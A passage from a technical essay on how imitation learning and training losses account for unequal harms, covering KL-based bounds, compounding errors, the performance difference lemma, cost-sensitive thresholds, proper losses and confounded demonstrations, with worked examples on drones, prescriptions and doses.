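Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where appending a token has a deterministic outcome and the reward depends only on the finished text. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text and found some to which the base model, Llama 2-chat, assigned extremely low probability. Producing the best of this text 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of reverse KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

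Those measurements describe the scores of learned reward models, and real harm may have a heavier tail. Financial returns do, as Kwa and colleagues point out, and clipping a stock-trading agent's reward would leave it no incentive to consider huge losses. Capping the recorded harm restores the bound on recorded harm but doesn't limit the actual harm.

Data may not show which kind of tail applies. In the example above, only about one in a billion of the demonstrator's decisions would cause harm above 1,000. A stricter rule, used in AI designs called quantilizers, caps how often the imitator takes any action at a fixed multiple of how often the demonstrator takes it. If that multiple is 2, the imitator's expected harm is at most double the demonstrator's, whichever kind of tail applies.

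For a single decision, a small divergence therefore gives these guarantees:

| Costs under the demonstrator | Small forward KL | Small reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Known maximum C | Excess at most C × √(KL / 2) | Excess at most C × √(KL / 2) |
| No maximum, light tail | No limit | Excess shrinks to zero with the divergence |
| No maximum, heavy tail | No limit | No limit |

### What a mistake in a sequence should count for

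A robot or a driver makes many decisions in a row, and the harm from one of them often appears later. The *performance difference lemma* lets us identify the decisions responsible for the harm, which we couldn't do by treating each trajectory as a single outcome and applying the bounds above to its total harm.

Consider a task with T steps. The *cost-to-go* Q_t(s, a) is the total expected cost from step t onward if the action at step t is a and the demonstrator makes every later decision. Let V_t(s) be the same total if the demonstrator also chooses the action at step t. The difference Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) is the rise in expected cost from taking action a once and then handing control back to the demonstrator. The lemma is an exact equation:

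imitator's expected cost − demonstrator's expected cost = sum over t of the average of [Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)]

The average at each step is over the states the imitator reaches and the actions it takes there.

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance difference lemma for tasks that continue indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Sun (2021) sets the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in effect solve that exercise with a proof in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

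Let J_k be the expected cost when the imitator makes the first k decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest. Then J_0 is the demonstrator's expected cost, J_T is the imitator's, and

J_T − J_0 = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_T − J_(T−1))

The arrangements behind J_k and J_(k−1) use the same policy before step k, so they reach each state at step k equally often. Both use the demonstrator after step k. They differ only in which policy acts at step k, so J_k − J_(k−1) is the average of Q_k(s, a) − V_k(s). Summing these differences over all steps gives the lemma.

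A mistake should therefore count in proportion to how often the imitator reaches the state where it occurs, multiplied by how much the mistake raises the demonstrator's cost-to-go. Differing from the demonstrator can also lower the cost-to-go, as when an imitator writes the correct dose where the doctor would occasionally write an overdose.

### A three-step example

To deliver a parcel to an island, a drone loads the parcel, charges its battery, flies to the island and lands. The demonstrator never makes a mistake and has a total cost of 0. The imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step.

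A loading mistake means repacking the parcel, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Missing the landing pad counts as 2. Leaving without a full battery does no harm at the time, but whatever the drone does after takeoff, it falls into the sea before reaching the island, which counts as 1,000.

| Step | Log loss on demonstrator's states (nats) | Chance of reaching the state | Rise in cost-to-go after a mistake | Contribution to excess cost |
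|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 0.01005 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Charge | 0.01005 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Land | 0.01005 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 |

Each entry in the last column is the chance of reaching the state, times the 1% mistake rate, times the rise. The total is 10.03, nearly all of it from charging. In the 1% of flights with a low battery, the landing decision adds nothing because even the demonstrator could no longer save the drone.

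Suppose an engineer can cut the mistake rate at one step to 0.1%. Log loss falls by the same amount whichever step the engineer picks, but the excess cost falls by 9 for charging, 0.02 for landing and 0.009 for loading. The immediate cost of each action would also be a bad guide to which step to pick, since leaving without a charge has an immediate cost of zero.

The charging decision is a *critical state*, where a small action error greatly raises the expected cost of what follows. Its importance still depends on how often it comes up. If only one flight in 100 went far enough to need a full battery, charging mistakes would contribute 0.1 instead of 10. Some imitation algorithms estimate the cost-to-go and train on it directly, but behavior cloning's data contains no information for estimating it.

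Behavior cloning also averages its loss over the wrong states for this purpose, because it trains on the states the demonstrator reached, while the lemma averages over the states the imitator reaches. Kakade and Langford describe a similar gap in reinforcement learning as a "measure mismatch".

### Errors that compound

That gap matters most when a mistake takes the imitator somewhere the demonstrator never went. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that can observe its own previous action. In recordings of human driving, a driver who braked a moment ago is usually still braking, so the car learns to predict each action from the last one. If it then brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

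Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator makes a mistake with average probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits. Then

excess expected cost ≤ T²ε

One factor of T arises because the imitator can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. Until then it is still on the demonstrator's path, so the probability of making a mistake during the task is at most Tε. The other factor arises because, after the first mistake, the imitator may incur the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step.

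The bound can be exact. Take a task of 100 steps in which a car that leaves the road can never return and pays 1 for every step from its mistake to the end. Three imitators all have an average mistake rate of 0.1% on the demonstrator's states:

| When the imitator leaves the road | Forward KL for the whole task (nats) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance at the first step, none later | 0.105 | 10 |
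| 0.1% chance at every step | 0.100 | 4.9 |
| 10% chance at the last step, none earlier | 0.105 | 0.1 |

The imitator that errs at the start causes an expected harm of 10, the full T²ε. The one that errs at the end has the same forward KL but causes a hundredth of the harm. If the task lasts 200 steps, the imitator with a constant mistake rate causes an expected harm of 18.8, almost four times as much as before.

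The same thing can happen in prediction tasks where each output becomes the input for the next prediction. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a model makes mistakes at rate ε when it receives the correct previous output. With ε = 0.1%, the model would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if it were corrected after every step. If it had to use its own outputs, the formula they give puts the average at 4.7.

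### Recoverable mistakes

The quadratic growth depends on mistakes that can't be undone. Suppose that no action raises the demonstrator's cost-to-go by more than u, and that ε is the mistake rate in the states the imitator itself reaches. Each step then contributes at most u × ε to the sum in the performance difference lemma, which gives the bound of Ross and colleagues:

excess expected cost ≤ uTε

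The value of u is small when the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps. If our car could return to the road immediately, u would be 1, and an imitator with a 0.1% mistake rate would have an expected cost of at most 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

Ordinary behavior cloning doesn't control the mistake rate in the states the imitator itself reaches. Ross and colleagues developed DAgger to do so. It runs the imitator, asks the demonstrator what to do in the states that come up, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. But DAgger doesn't change the task, so irreversible mistakes stay irreversible. *Of Moments and Matching (2021)* proves that when a mistake can do harm on the order of T, a mistake rate of κ in a single state can produce an excess on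 the order of κT², even with this kind of feedback. Reducing the excess to κT would require a mistake rate of about κ/T, which shrinks as the task gets longer.

Spencer and colleagues describe an intermediate case, where the demonstrator sometimes strays and so leaves examples of how to recover. If the imitator visits no state more than M times as often as the demonstrator does, cloning's excess is at most TMuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. For instance, if the demonstrator spends one step in 10,000 on the verge and the imitator spends one in 100, M is at least 100.

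Compounding errors do not appear in every experiment. Spencer and colleagues cloned demonstrators on seven common control benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and the clones mostly performed nearly as well as the demonstrators. On a simulated two-legged walker, the clone's average reward was 5,349, compared with 5,496 for the demonstrator. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, because the trained models can represent these demonstrators almost exactly. When ε is close to zero, T²ε can be small even for a long task.

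### When log loss removes the growth with length

The T² bound assumes only that the imitator makes mistakes at a certain rate per step and that total cost can grow with the length of the task. Changing both assumptions can remove T from the bound.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and let R be the largest possible difference in total cost between two trajectories. For each demonstrated trajectory, let h be the probability that the imitator would choose every one of the demonstrator's actions along it. The environment behaves the same way for both policies, so the imitator produces that trajectory h times as often as the demonstrator. The total variation between their trajectories is therefore the average of 1 − h. Since 1 − h is never more than −ln h, and −ln h is the log loss summed over the trajectory,

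excess expected cost ≤ R × (average log loss per trajectory)

The number of steps, T, doesn't appear directly in the bound, but it can still affect the bound through R, which equals T if each step can do up to 1 unit of harm, or through the log loss, which may add up over a longer trajectory.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) report a 2024 finding by Foster and colleagues that minimizing log loss can keep imitation from getting worse as tasks get longer. This is possible because log-loss training can control the error over whole trajectories. Suppose training uses n demonstrated trajectories to choose among N policies, including the demonstrator's. By standard maximum likelihood theory, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and demonstrator's trajectory distributions is then around (ln N) / n. If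 the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, the excess is at most R times this squared distance.

The number of candidate policies, N, need not grow with the number of steps, T, if one policy with shared parameters handles every step. If a separate policy is trained for each step, ln N grows in proportion to T, and the dependence on length returns. The argument also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, so it does not cover the error that remains because of limited capacity.

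Even when the bound does not depend on length, it still depends on severity, through R. With ln N = 20 and 10,000 demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance is around 0.002, so the bound on the excess is about 2 if R is 1,000 and about 2,000 if R is a million. For demonstrators whose behavior varies, the general bound uses the unsquared distance, which raises the figure for R = 1,000 from about 2 to about 45.

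To compare the bounds, take a task of 1,000 steps and a mistake rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Assumption about cost | Assumption about error | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step costs between 0 and 1 | Rate ε on the demonstrator's states | T²ε | 10 |
| A mistake raises the cost-to-go by at most u = 2 | Rate ε on the demonstrator's states, and no state visited more than M = 100 times as often | TMuε | 2 |
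| A mistake raises the cost-to-go by at most u = 2 | Rate ε on the imitator's own states | uTε | 0.02 |
| Total costs differ by at most R = 1 | Log loss of about Tε per trajectory | RTε | 0.01 |

The last bound is the lowest only because R, the difference in cost between the worst and best trajectories, is 1. If R were 1,000, this bound would rise to 10, the same as the quadratic bound.

### Continuous actions

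All four bounds count a mistake whenever the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's. That works for words or chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so an imitator that predicts a single angle will almost never match the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner given n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1 can predict it to within about 1/n, yet still be wrong almost everywhere if only an exact match counts as right. The mistake rate ε is then 1, and the bound T²ε exceeds the largest cost the task can have.

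A bound for continuous actions has to use the size of each error. If the cost-to-go changes by at most L for each unit of change in the action, the imitator's excess cost is at most L times the average distance between the two policies' actions, summed over the steps. This follows from the performance difference lemma with the two policies' roles reversed, so the average is over the demonstrator's states, where training measures the error, and the cost-to-go is the imitator's. But L then depends on how the imitator responds to its own deviations. If its response at each step makes the deviation 5% larger, an initial error of 0.001 grows to 0.13 after 100 steps and to about 17 after 200.

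Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in systems that look safe. In their construction, the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when nobody is controlling the system and when the demonstrator is. The demonstrator's policy is smooth and has no randomness. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a small change in state or action changes that cost only slightly. Even so, for any learner that produces a smooth policy, possibly with random noise that is the same in every state, there is a system in the family where

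excess expected cost ≥ constant × 1.05^T × (achievable error on the demonstrator's states)

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each demonstrator's corrections stabilize its own system and destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but a poor imitation. A smooth policy that imitates well must therefore destabilize one of the two, and small errors then grow at every step.

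The result holds even if the learner is given the cost function, because every system in the construction has the same one. The learner still lacks information about how the system responds to its actions. The theorem does not apply to GAIL, which acts in the environment during training and can observe the deviations grow.

Other kinds of policy can avoid the exponential growth in this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several on a simulated version of the hard system. A standard cloned policy trained with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and committing to 4 or 8 actions at a time helped further. Over the full run, though, taking random actions or no action at all led to smaller errors than any learned policy, because the system's own stability kept errors from accumulating.

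Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable when left alone, no method using only recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. They also prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids this growth, even in such systems, if the demonstrator's policy is smooth and stabilizing and the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states.

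## Cost-sensitive decisions from accurate probabilities

One long-standing way to handle unequal mistakes is to train a model to give accurate probabilities and consider how bad each mistake would be only when choosing an action. This approach comes from classification, the task of assigning a case to one of several categories, and it provides the best argument for training objectives that ignore harm.

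### The cost matrix and the threshold

Suppose a pharmacy's software reads each prescription and either flags it for a pharmacist or lets it through. Flagging a correct prescription is a false alarm, with a penalty of 1, and letting a wrong one through is a miss, with a penalty of 99.

| | Prescription is correct | Prescription is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 0 | 99 |
| Flag it | 1 | 0 |

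A table like this is a *cost matrix*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, defines its entry C(i, j) as the cost of acting as if category i were true when the truth is j. If P(j|x) is the probability of category j given the observed facts x, the *minimum-expected-cost rule* chooses the i with the lowest value of

Σ over j of P(j|x) × C(i, j)

Let p be the probability that a prescription is wrong. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × 99. Flagging is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ 99p, which means p ≥ 0.01. The software should flag any prescription with at least a 1% chance of being wrong.

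With 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "correct", the same steps give Elkan's general threshold:

p* = [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] / [C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1)]

If correct decisions cost nothing, the probability threshold for raising an alarm is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 10 and 990 give the same 1% threshold as costs of 1 and 99.

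It can therefore be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card purchase that is probably legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a purchase of x dollars loses the bank x dollars if the purchase is fraudulent and earns it 0.02x if not. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x), which is 15.5% for a $100 purchase and 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase. The costs depend on the size of the purchase, but the bank needs only one model of the probability of fraud.

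### Rebalancing the training data

Ordinary classifiers are designed to make as few errors as possible, which amounts to using a probability threshold of 50%. When only 1% of cases are positive, they are likely to label everything negative. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that this is often right if both kinds of error are equally bad.

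Elkan's *rebalancing theorem* gives a way to build unequal costs into the training data. Suppose a learning method has a built-in threshold p₀ and the costs call for a threshold p*. The engineer should multiply the number of negative examples, here the correct prescriptions, by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

This factor is 1/99 when p* = 0.01 and p₀ = 0.5. If a dataset has 100 wrong and 9,900 correct prescriptions, the engineer would keep all the wrong ones and 100 of the correct ones.

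This works because it turns a 1% chance of being wrong into a 50% chance in the new data. If a group of prescriptions that look identical to the software has 99 correct ones for every wrong one, keeping one in 99 of the correct ones leaves equal numbers of each. Groups that started above 1% end up above 50%, and groups that started below 1% end up below 50%. The correct prescriptions that remain must be representative of those removed. Instead of deleting any, the engineer can give each correct prescription a weight of 1/99 in the loss.

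The same arithmetic can adapt a trained model to a new setting. Suppose 1% of the prescriptions in the training data were wrong, and the model gives one prescription a 5% chance of being wrong. In a hospital where only 0.1% are wrong, the odds shrink by a factor of about 10 and the probability falls to about 0.5%, below the threshold for flagging. Elkan proves that this correction is exact if wrong prescriptions look the same in the hospital as in the training data, and correct ones do too.

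Elkan proved the rebalancing theorem but advises engineers to learn probabilities from the unaltered data and apply the costs afterward. Rebalancing had little effect on the two kinds of method Elkan analyzed. A Bayesian classifier that models each category separately changes only its estimate of how common each category is. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, uses mostly the same questions.

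This advice depends on good probability estimates, especially near the threshold. Elkan warns that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of a case as independent within each category, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. These classifiers often still rank cases correctly, so an engineer can find a suitable threshold by experiment. Elkan's analysis did not cover neural networks.

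### Log loss as a sum over cost ratios

Applying costs afterward requires a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities. A *proper loss* does this because its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for ways to score school tests so that students maximize their expected score only by honestly reporting how likely they think each answer is.

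If an event has probability η and the model reports q, the average log loss is −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = η, so log loss is proper. Absolute error is not, because its average, η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q, is lowest at q = 0 whenever η is below one half. A model trained with absolute error would report 0 for a prescription with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the software would let it through.

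Proper losses are also connected to costs. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The threshold is then c itself, and the pharmacy's costs of 1 and 99 become 0.01 and 0.99. Let L_c be the cost that results from acting whenever the reported probability q is above c. Then every proper loss for a yes-or-no event, apart from some degenerate cases, has the form

loss = ∫ L_c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

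where the weight w(c) is never negative. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace this formula back to Shuford and colleagues. For squared error, w(c) is constant. For log loss, it is 1 / (c(1 − c)).

The log loss case is easy to check. Imagine one decision-maker for each value of c, all using the same reported probability q. If the event happens, those with thresholds above q have failed to act, and each pays 1 − c. The weighted total is

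∫ (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ (1 / c) dc = −ln q, for c from q to 1

If the event doesn't happen, those with thresholds below q have acted needlessly, and their weighted total is −ln(1 − q). In both cases, the total is the log loss.

The weight is about 101 at c = 0.01 but only 4 at c = 0.5, and Buja and colleagues note that log loss relies heavily on extreme probabilities. But the weight is spread evenly over the ratio between the two costs on a logarithmic scale, so log loss covers every cost ratio without favoring any. For example, cost ratios between 1:10 and 1:100 get the same total weight as those between 1:100 and 1:1,000.

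The formula also shows what forward KL measures when a model reports the probability of an event. If the truth is η and the model reports q, only decision-makers with thresholds between the two choose wrongly. Forward KL is the weighted total of their excess costs. Two equally large divergences can therefore have different effects on the pharmacy, whose threshold is 1%:

| True probability | Reported probability | Forward KL (nats) | Pharmacy's decision | Excess expected cost |
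|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.013 | Lets it through, wrongly | 1 |
| 50% | 58% | 0.013 | Flags it, correctly | 0 |

An engineer who knows the threshold in advance can choose a proper loss with most of its weight near that threshold. Buja and colleagues expect this to help most when a simple model, such as a linear one, cannot fit the true probabilities everywhere.

### The costs inside an f-divergence

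Reid and Williamson show that every f-divergence is also a weighted sum over decision problems. But when the divergence is between a demonstrator and an imitator, each decision is about which of them produced an outcome.

Suppose an auditor sees one prescription and must guess whether the doctor or an imitator wrote it, when both are equally likely. Without reading it, the auditor is wrong half the time. The auditor can identify imitator A in the 1% of cases where it writes "10 mg each day", which lowers the error rate to 49.5%. The auditor can identify imitator B equally often, when it writes "100 mg daily", so the error rate is again 49.5%.

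An f-divergence adds up such reductions in the auditor's error over all possible starting odds, with weights set by f. Setting different penalties for mistaking the doctor for the imitator and the imitator for the doctor is equivalent to changing the starting odds. These penalties don't include the harm to the patient, whatever f is.

### One model for every later cost matrix

Leaving costs out of training lets one model serve people with different costs, provided its probabilities are accurate. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether someone has an infectious disease. A probability low enough to let the person go for a stroll may be too high to let them work in a nursing home. Future treatments may also bring risks and benefits that nobody could have included in the training loss.

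Nobody can learn the exact probabilities in general, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that common methods such as logistic regression offer only weak guarantees when the truth lies outside the class of models. They therefore aim for something more modest, an *omnipredictor*, whose predictions can be used to choose actions for any loss in a given family. For each loss, a simple formula turns the predicted probability into an action, without using the data again. These actions must do almost as well as the best rule in some comparison class, even if that rule was chosen for that particular loss.

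Gopalan and colleagues prove that *multicalibration* is enough for a broad family of convex losses. In its exact form, multicalibration requires that, among cases given the same prediction, the prediction equals the share that turn out positive and no rule in the comparison class is correlated with the outcome.

The proof compares any such rule with a fixed action for the whole group. Since the rule is uncorrelated with the outcome, its average action is the same whether the outcome is positive or negative. With a convex loss, replacing varied actions with their average never increases the expected loss. So a fixed action does at least as well as the rule, and the best fixed action depends only on the predicted probability.

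Engineers can also correct an existing predictor. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that an old algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators, produces an omnipredictor relative to all corrections that preserve the order of the predictions. For example, a predictor might assign a probability of 2% to one group of cases and 4% to another group of the same size. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second turn out positive, the algorithm merges the groups and assigns both a probability of 2%.

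In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) write that cost-agnostic and cost-sensitive training lead to equally good decisions when data and model capacity are unlimited. They prove that this equivalence can fail when model capacity is limited, but they also say that cost-sensitive training gives up the benefit of being able to serve many decision-makers.

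This is a serious defense of uniform matching because the same language model may later write children's stories and check prescriptions, and nobody can write one cost matrix for every use before pretraining begins.

### Sampling and deciding

The defense depends on someone using the probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. An imitator normally samples actions in proportion to their probabilities instead.

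Suppose a language model has learned from notes by pharmacists who always judged prescriptions correctly. It reads a new prescription and must complete the note with "correct" or "wrong". The model gives "wrong" a probability of 5%, and 5% of prescriptions that look like this one really are wrong. The pharmacy flags the prescription if the model writes "wrong". With the same costs as before, the results are:

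| How the model chooses its answer | Chance of flagging | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-expected-cost rule | 100% | 0.95 |
| Sampling | 5% | 4.75 |
| Most probable answer | 0% | 4.95 |

All three methods start from the same accurate probability, but sampling has five times the cost of the minimum-expected-cost rule. Yet sampling matches the pharmacists' notes perfectly, with a forward KL of zero, while always writing "wrong" would have an infinite forward KL. An engineer can add a rule after training that takes costs into account when choosing outputs, but must get those costs from somewhere else.

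### What people do and what actions cause

In the pharmacy example, the model's answer doesn't change whether the prescription is wrong, but when an imitator prescribes a drug or steers a car, its output changes what happens next. If the imitator gives "10 mg" a probability of 80%, that is the probability that the doctor will write "10 mg", not the probability that 10 mg will help the patient.

Yu (2026) makes this distinction precise in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, behavior cloning recovers only P(action | history), the probability of each demonstrator action given the history the learner sees. Choosing well requires estimating P(outcome | history, do(action)), the probability of each outcome when someone sets the action from outside, and then comparing the outcomes.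 Predicting the future is not enough by itself, because Yu proves that a model that first predicts what will happen and then infers the demonstrator's action learns the same policy as behavior cloning under the same ideal conditions.

Demonstrations may not contain the information needed for the comparison. They don't show what happens after actions that the demonstrator never took, and they can mislead when the demonstrator knew something the records omit. Suppose 20% of patients have kidney disease, and each dose harms the following shares of patients:

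| Dose | Patients with kidney disease | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 10% | 2% |
| 10 mg | 40% | 1% |

A doctor who sees a kidney test gives 5 mg to patients with kidney disease and 10 mg to everyone else. Harm occurs in 10% of patients on 5 mg and 1% of patients on 10 mg. If the records omit the test, the larger dose looks ten times safer because the doctor gave it only to healthier patients.

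| Policy | Patients harmed |
|---|---|
| Doctor, using the kidney test | 2.8% |
| 5 mg for everyone | 3.6% |
| Imitator, choosing 10 mg at random 80% of the time | 7.8% |
| 10 mg for everyone, as the records suggest | 8.8% |

Here, applying the minimum-expected-cost rule to the recorded outcomes does more harm than sampling doses as an imitator would. The rule is sound, but its probabilities describe outcomes among the patients who received each dose rather than the dose's effect on a new patient.

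Recorded outcomes reveal the effects of actions if the records include every relevant influence on the demonstrator's choice and the demonstrator sometimes took each action in each kind of situation. Otherwise, more demonstrations may not help. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which every method that learns only from observation makes bad choices in the worst case, even with unlimited data. In these environments, a single informative experiment is enough to choose perfectly.

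Hidden information can also lead an imitator to mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, a problem that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes in models that predict sequences. If our imitator writes "10 mg", it may then treat the patient as having healthy kidneys, because the doctor wrote "10 mg" only for such patients, and it might prescribe a second drug that is dangerous in kidney disease. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the patient until their effects appear. The problem doesn't arise if no hidden factor influenced the demonstrator, and the paper notes that it could be insignificant in many domains.

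Asking a model to imitate only successful attempts doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) considers training data with a few examples of excellent behavior and many of poor behavior. Suppose most climbers who try a short, difficult route fall, while a few experts climb it safely. A model can correctly learn that taking the short route predicts a fall. If an engineer then asks it for the actions of a successful climber, it may avoid that route even when the experts' way up is best.

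## When costs have to enter training

Applying costs after training requires accurate probabilities, which a small model may not be able to represent. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that such a model may still be able to represent the right decisions. Training on the costs can then give better results than any threshold applied afterward.

### A boundary that no threshold can reach

Their example has two features, which we can put in the pharmacy's terms. The first, x₁, is how far a prescribed dose lies above or below a reference level for that drug. The second, x₂, is the typical scale of the drug's doses, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the prescriptions are wrong. For a given x₂, x₁ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of x₂ and an average of +x₂ for wrong prescriptions and −x₂ for correct ones. A miss costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1, so the software should flag any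 prescription with at least a 1/6 chance of being wrong.

Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the odds that a prescription is wrong:

ln(odds) = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / (2x₂²) = 2x₁ / x₂

A probability of 1/6 means odds of 1/5, so the software should flag when x₁ ≥ ½ ln(1/5) × x₂, or about −0.80x₂. On a graph with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, this boundary is a tilted straight line.

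A linear model trained with log loss (cross-entropy) computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it to a probability. If we flip the sign of x₁ and swap the labels "correct" and "wrong", the data don't change, so the weights (w₁, w₂) and (w₁, −w₂) have the same loss. Log loss is convex in the weights, so the loss at their midpoint, (w₁, 0), is no higher. The best model therefore ignores x₂ and gives all prescriptions with the same x₁ the same score.

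| x₁ | x₂ | True chance of being wrong | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 34% | Flag |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 12% | Let through |

No threshold gives the right decision for both of these prescriptions, because changing the threshold moves the vertical boundary left or right but cannot tilt it. The expected cost per prescription is about 0.48 with a 50% threshold, 0.35 with the best possible threshold, and 0.30 with the tilted line.

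A *weighted hinge loss* can find the tilted line. Let y be +1 for a wrong prescription and −1 for a correct one, and let s be the model's output, between −1 and 1. The loss is max(0, 1 − ys), multiplied by 5 for wrong prescriptions. If p is the chance that a prescription is wrong, its expected loss is

5p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s)

This is a straight line in s, so its lowest point is at s = 1 if p is above 1/6 and at s = −1 if p is below. The ideal output is therefore the decision itself, which a linear model can approach by making its score very steep around the tilted line.

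### What the theorems assume

Finocchiaro and colleagues use the example to prove that, with linear models, minimizing a loss and then choosing a threshold can fail to find a linear rule that makes the best possible decisions, even when one exists. The result holds for any proper loss that treats the two categories as mirror images, and for any pair of unequal costs.

Their positive result covers a family of piecewise-linear losses built from the cost matrix, including the weighted hinge. It assumes that some model in the class makes the best possible decisions once its outputs are rounded to decisions. It also assumes that models in the class can get arbitrarily close to those rounded outputs without their losses growing out of control. The class need not contain the true probabilities, but an engineer usually cannot check whether it contains the best decision rule.

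Weighted log loss needs more assumptions. With our costs, its ideal output is 5p / (5p + 1 − p), which still varies with p. If the model cannot represent that curve, its best fit may put the boundary in the wrong place. To rule this out, Finocchiaro and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and that the parameters giving the right decisions are also the only ones that minimize the weighted loss. Weighted log loss satisfies the convexity assumption for linear models, but weighted squared error generally does not.

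An example with four groups of cases shows that the other assumption can fail. A miss costs 0.7 and a false alarm costs 0.3, so the threshold for flagging a case is a 30% probability that it is positive.

| x₁, x₂ | Share of cases | Chance of being positive | Best decision | Decision from weighted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 1 | 45% | 12% | Negative | Negative |
| −1, 3 | 5% | 42% | Positive | Negative |
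| 1, 3 | 45% | 58% | Positive | Positive |
| 2, 1 | 5% | 88% | Positive | Positive |

The score x₁ + x₂ gets all four groups right, but weighted log loss is lower for 0.677x₁ + 0.204x₂, which comes close to the ideal output for the two common groups and gets a rare one wrong.

Finocchiaro and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Mao, Mohri and Zhong that gives guarantees for general performance measures in two-category problems. They report that the 2025 paper's method does not extend to costs written in this form.

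### Results on real datasets

The experiments compared four methods: log loss, log loss with a search for better decision thresholds, weighted log loss, and a hinge-type loss built from the cost matrix. They used three public datasets, on credit risk, students' progress and diabetes, plus 10,000 samples from the two-feature example. The table gives the average cost on test data for linear models and for a four-layer neural network.

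| Dataset | Model | Log loss | Log loss with search | Weighted log loss | Hinge-type loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature example | Linear | 0.427 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| | Network | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| German Credit | Linear | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| | Network | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Student Performance | Linear | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| | Network | 0.622 | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
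| Diabetes | Linear | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| | Network | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

On the first three datasets, the hinge-type loss beat log loss with a search, but its advantage shrank when the network replaced the linear model. On German Credit, the advantage fell from 0.054 to 0.006, which is within the margin of error. This fits the theory, since a larger model can represent the probabilities better.

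The diabetes results don't fit this pattern. With a linear model, the threshold search beat the hinge-type loss. The network trained with log loss did much worse than the one trained with the hinge-type loss, but it also did worse than the linear model, even on the training data. That suggests a problem with the training run rather than the network's capacity.

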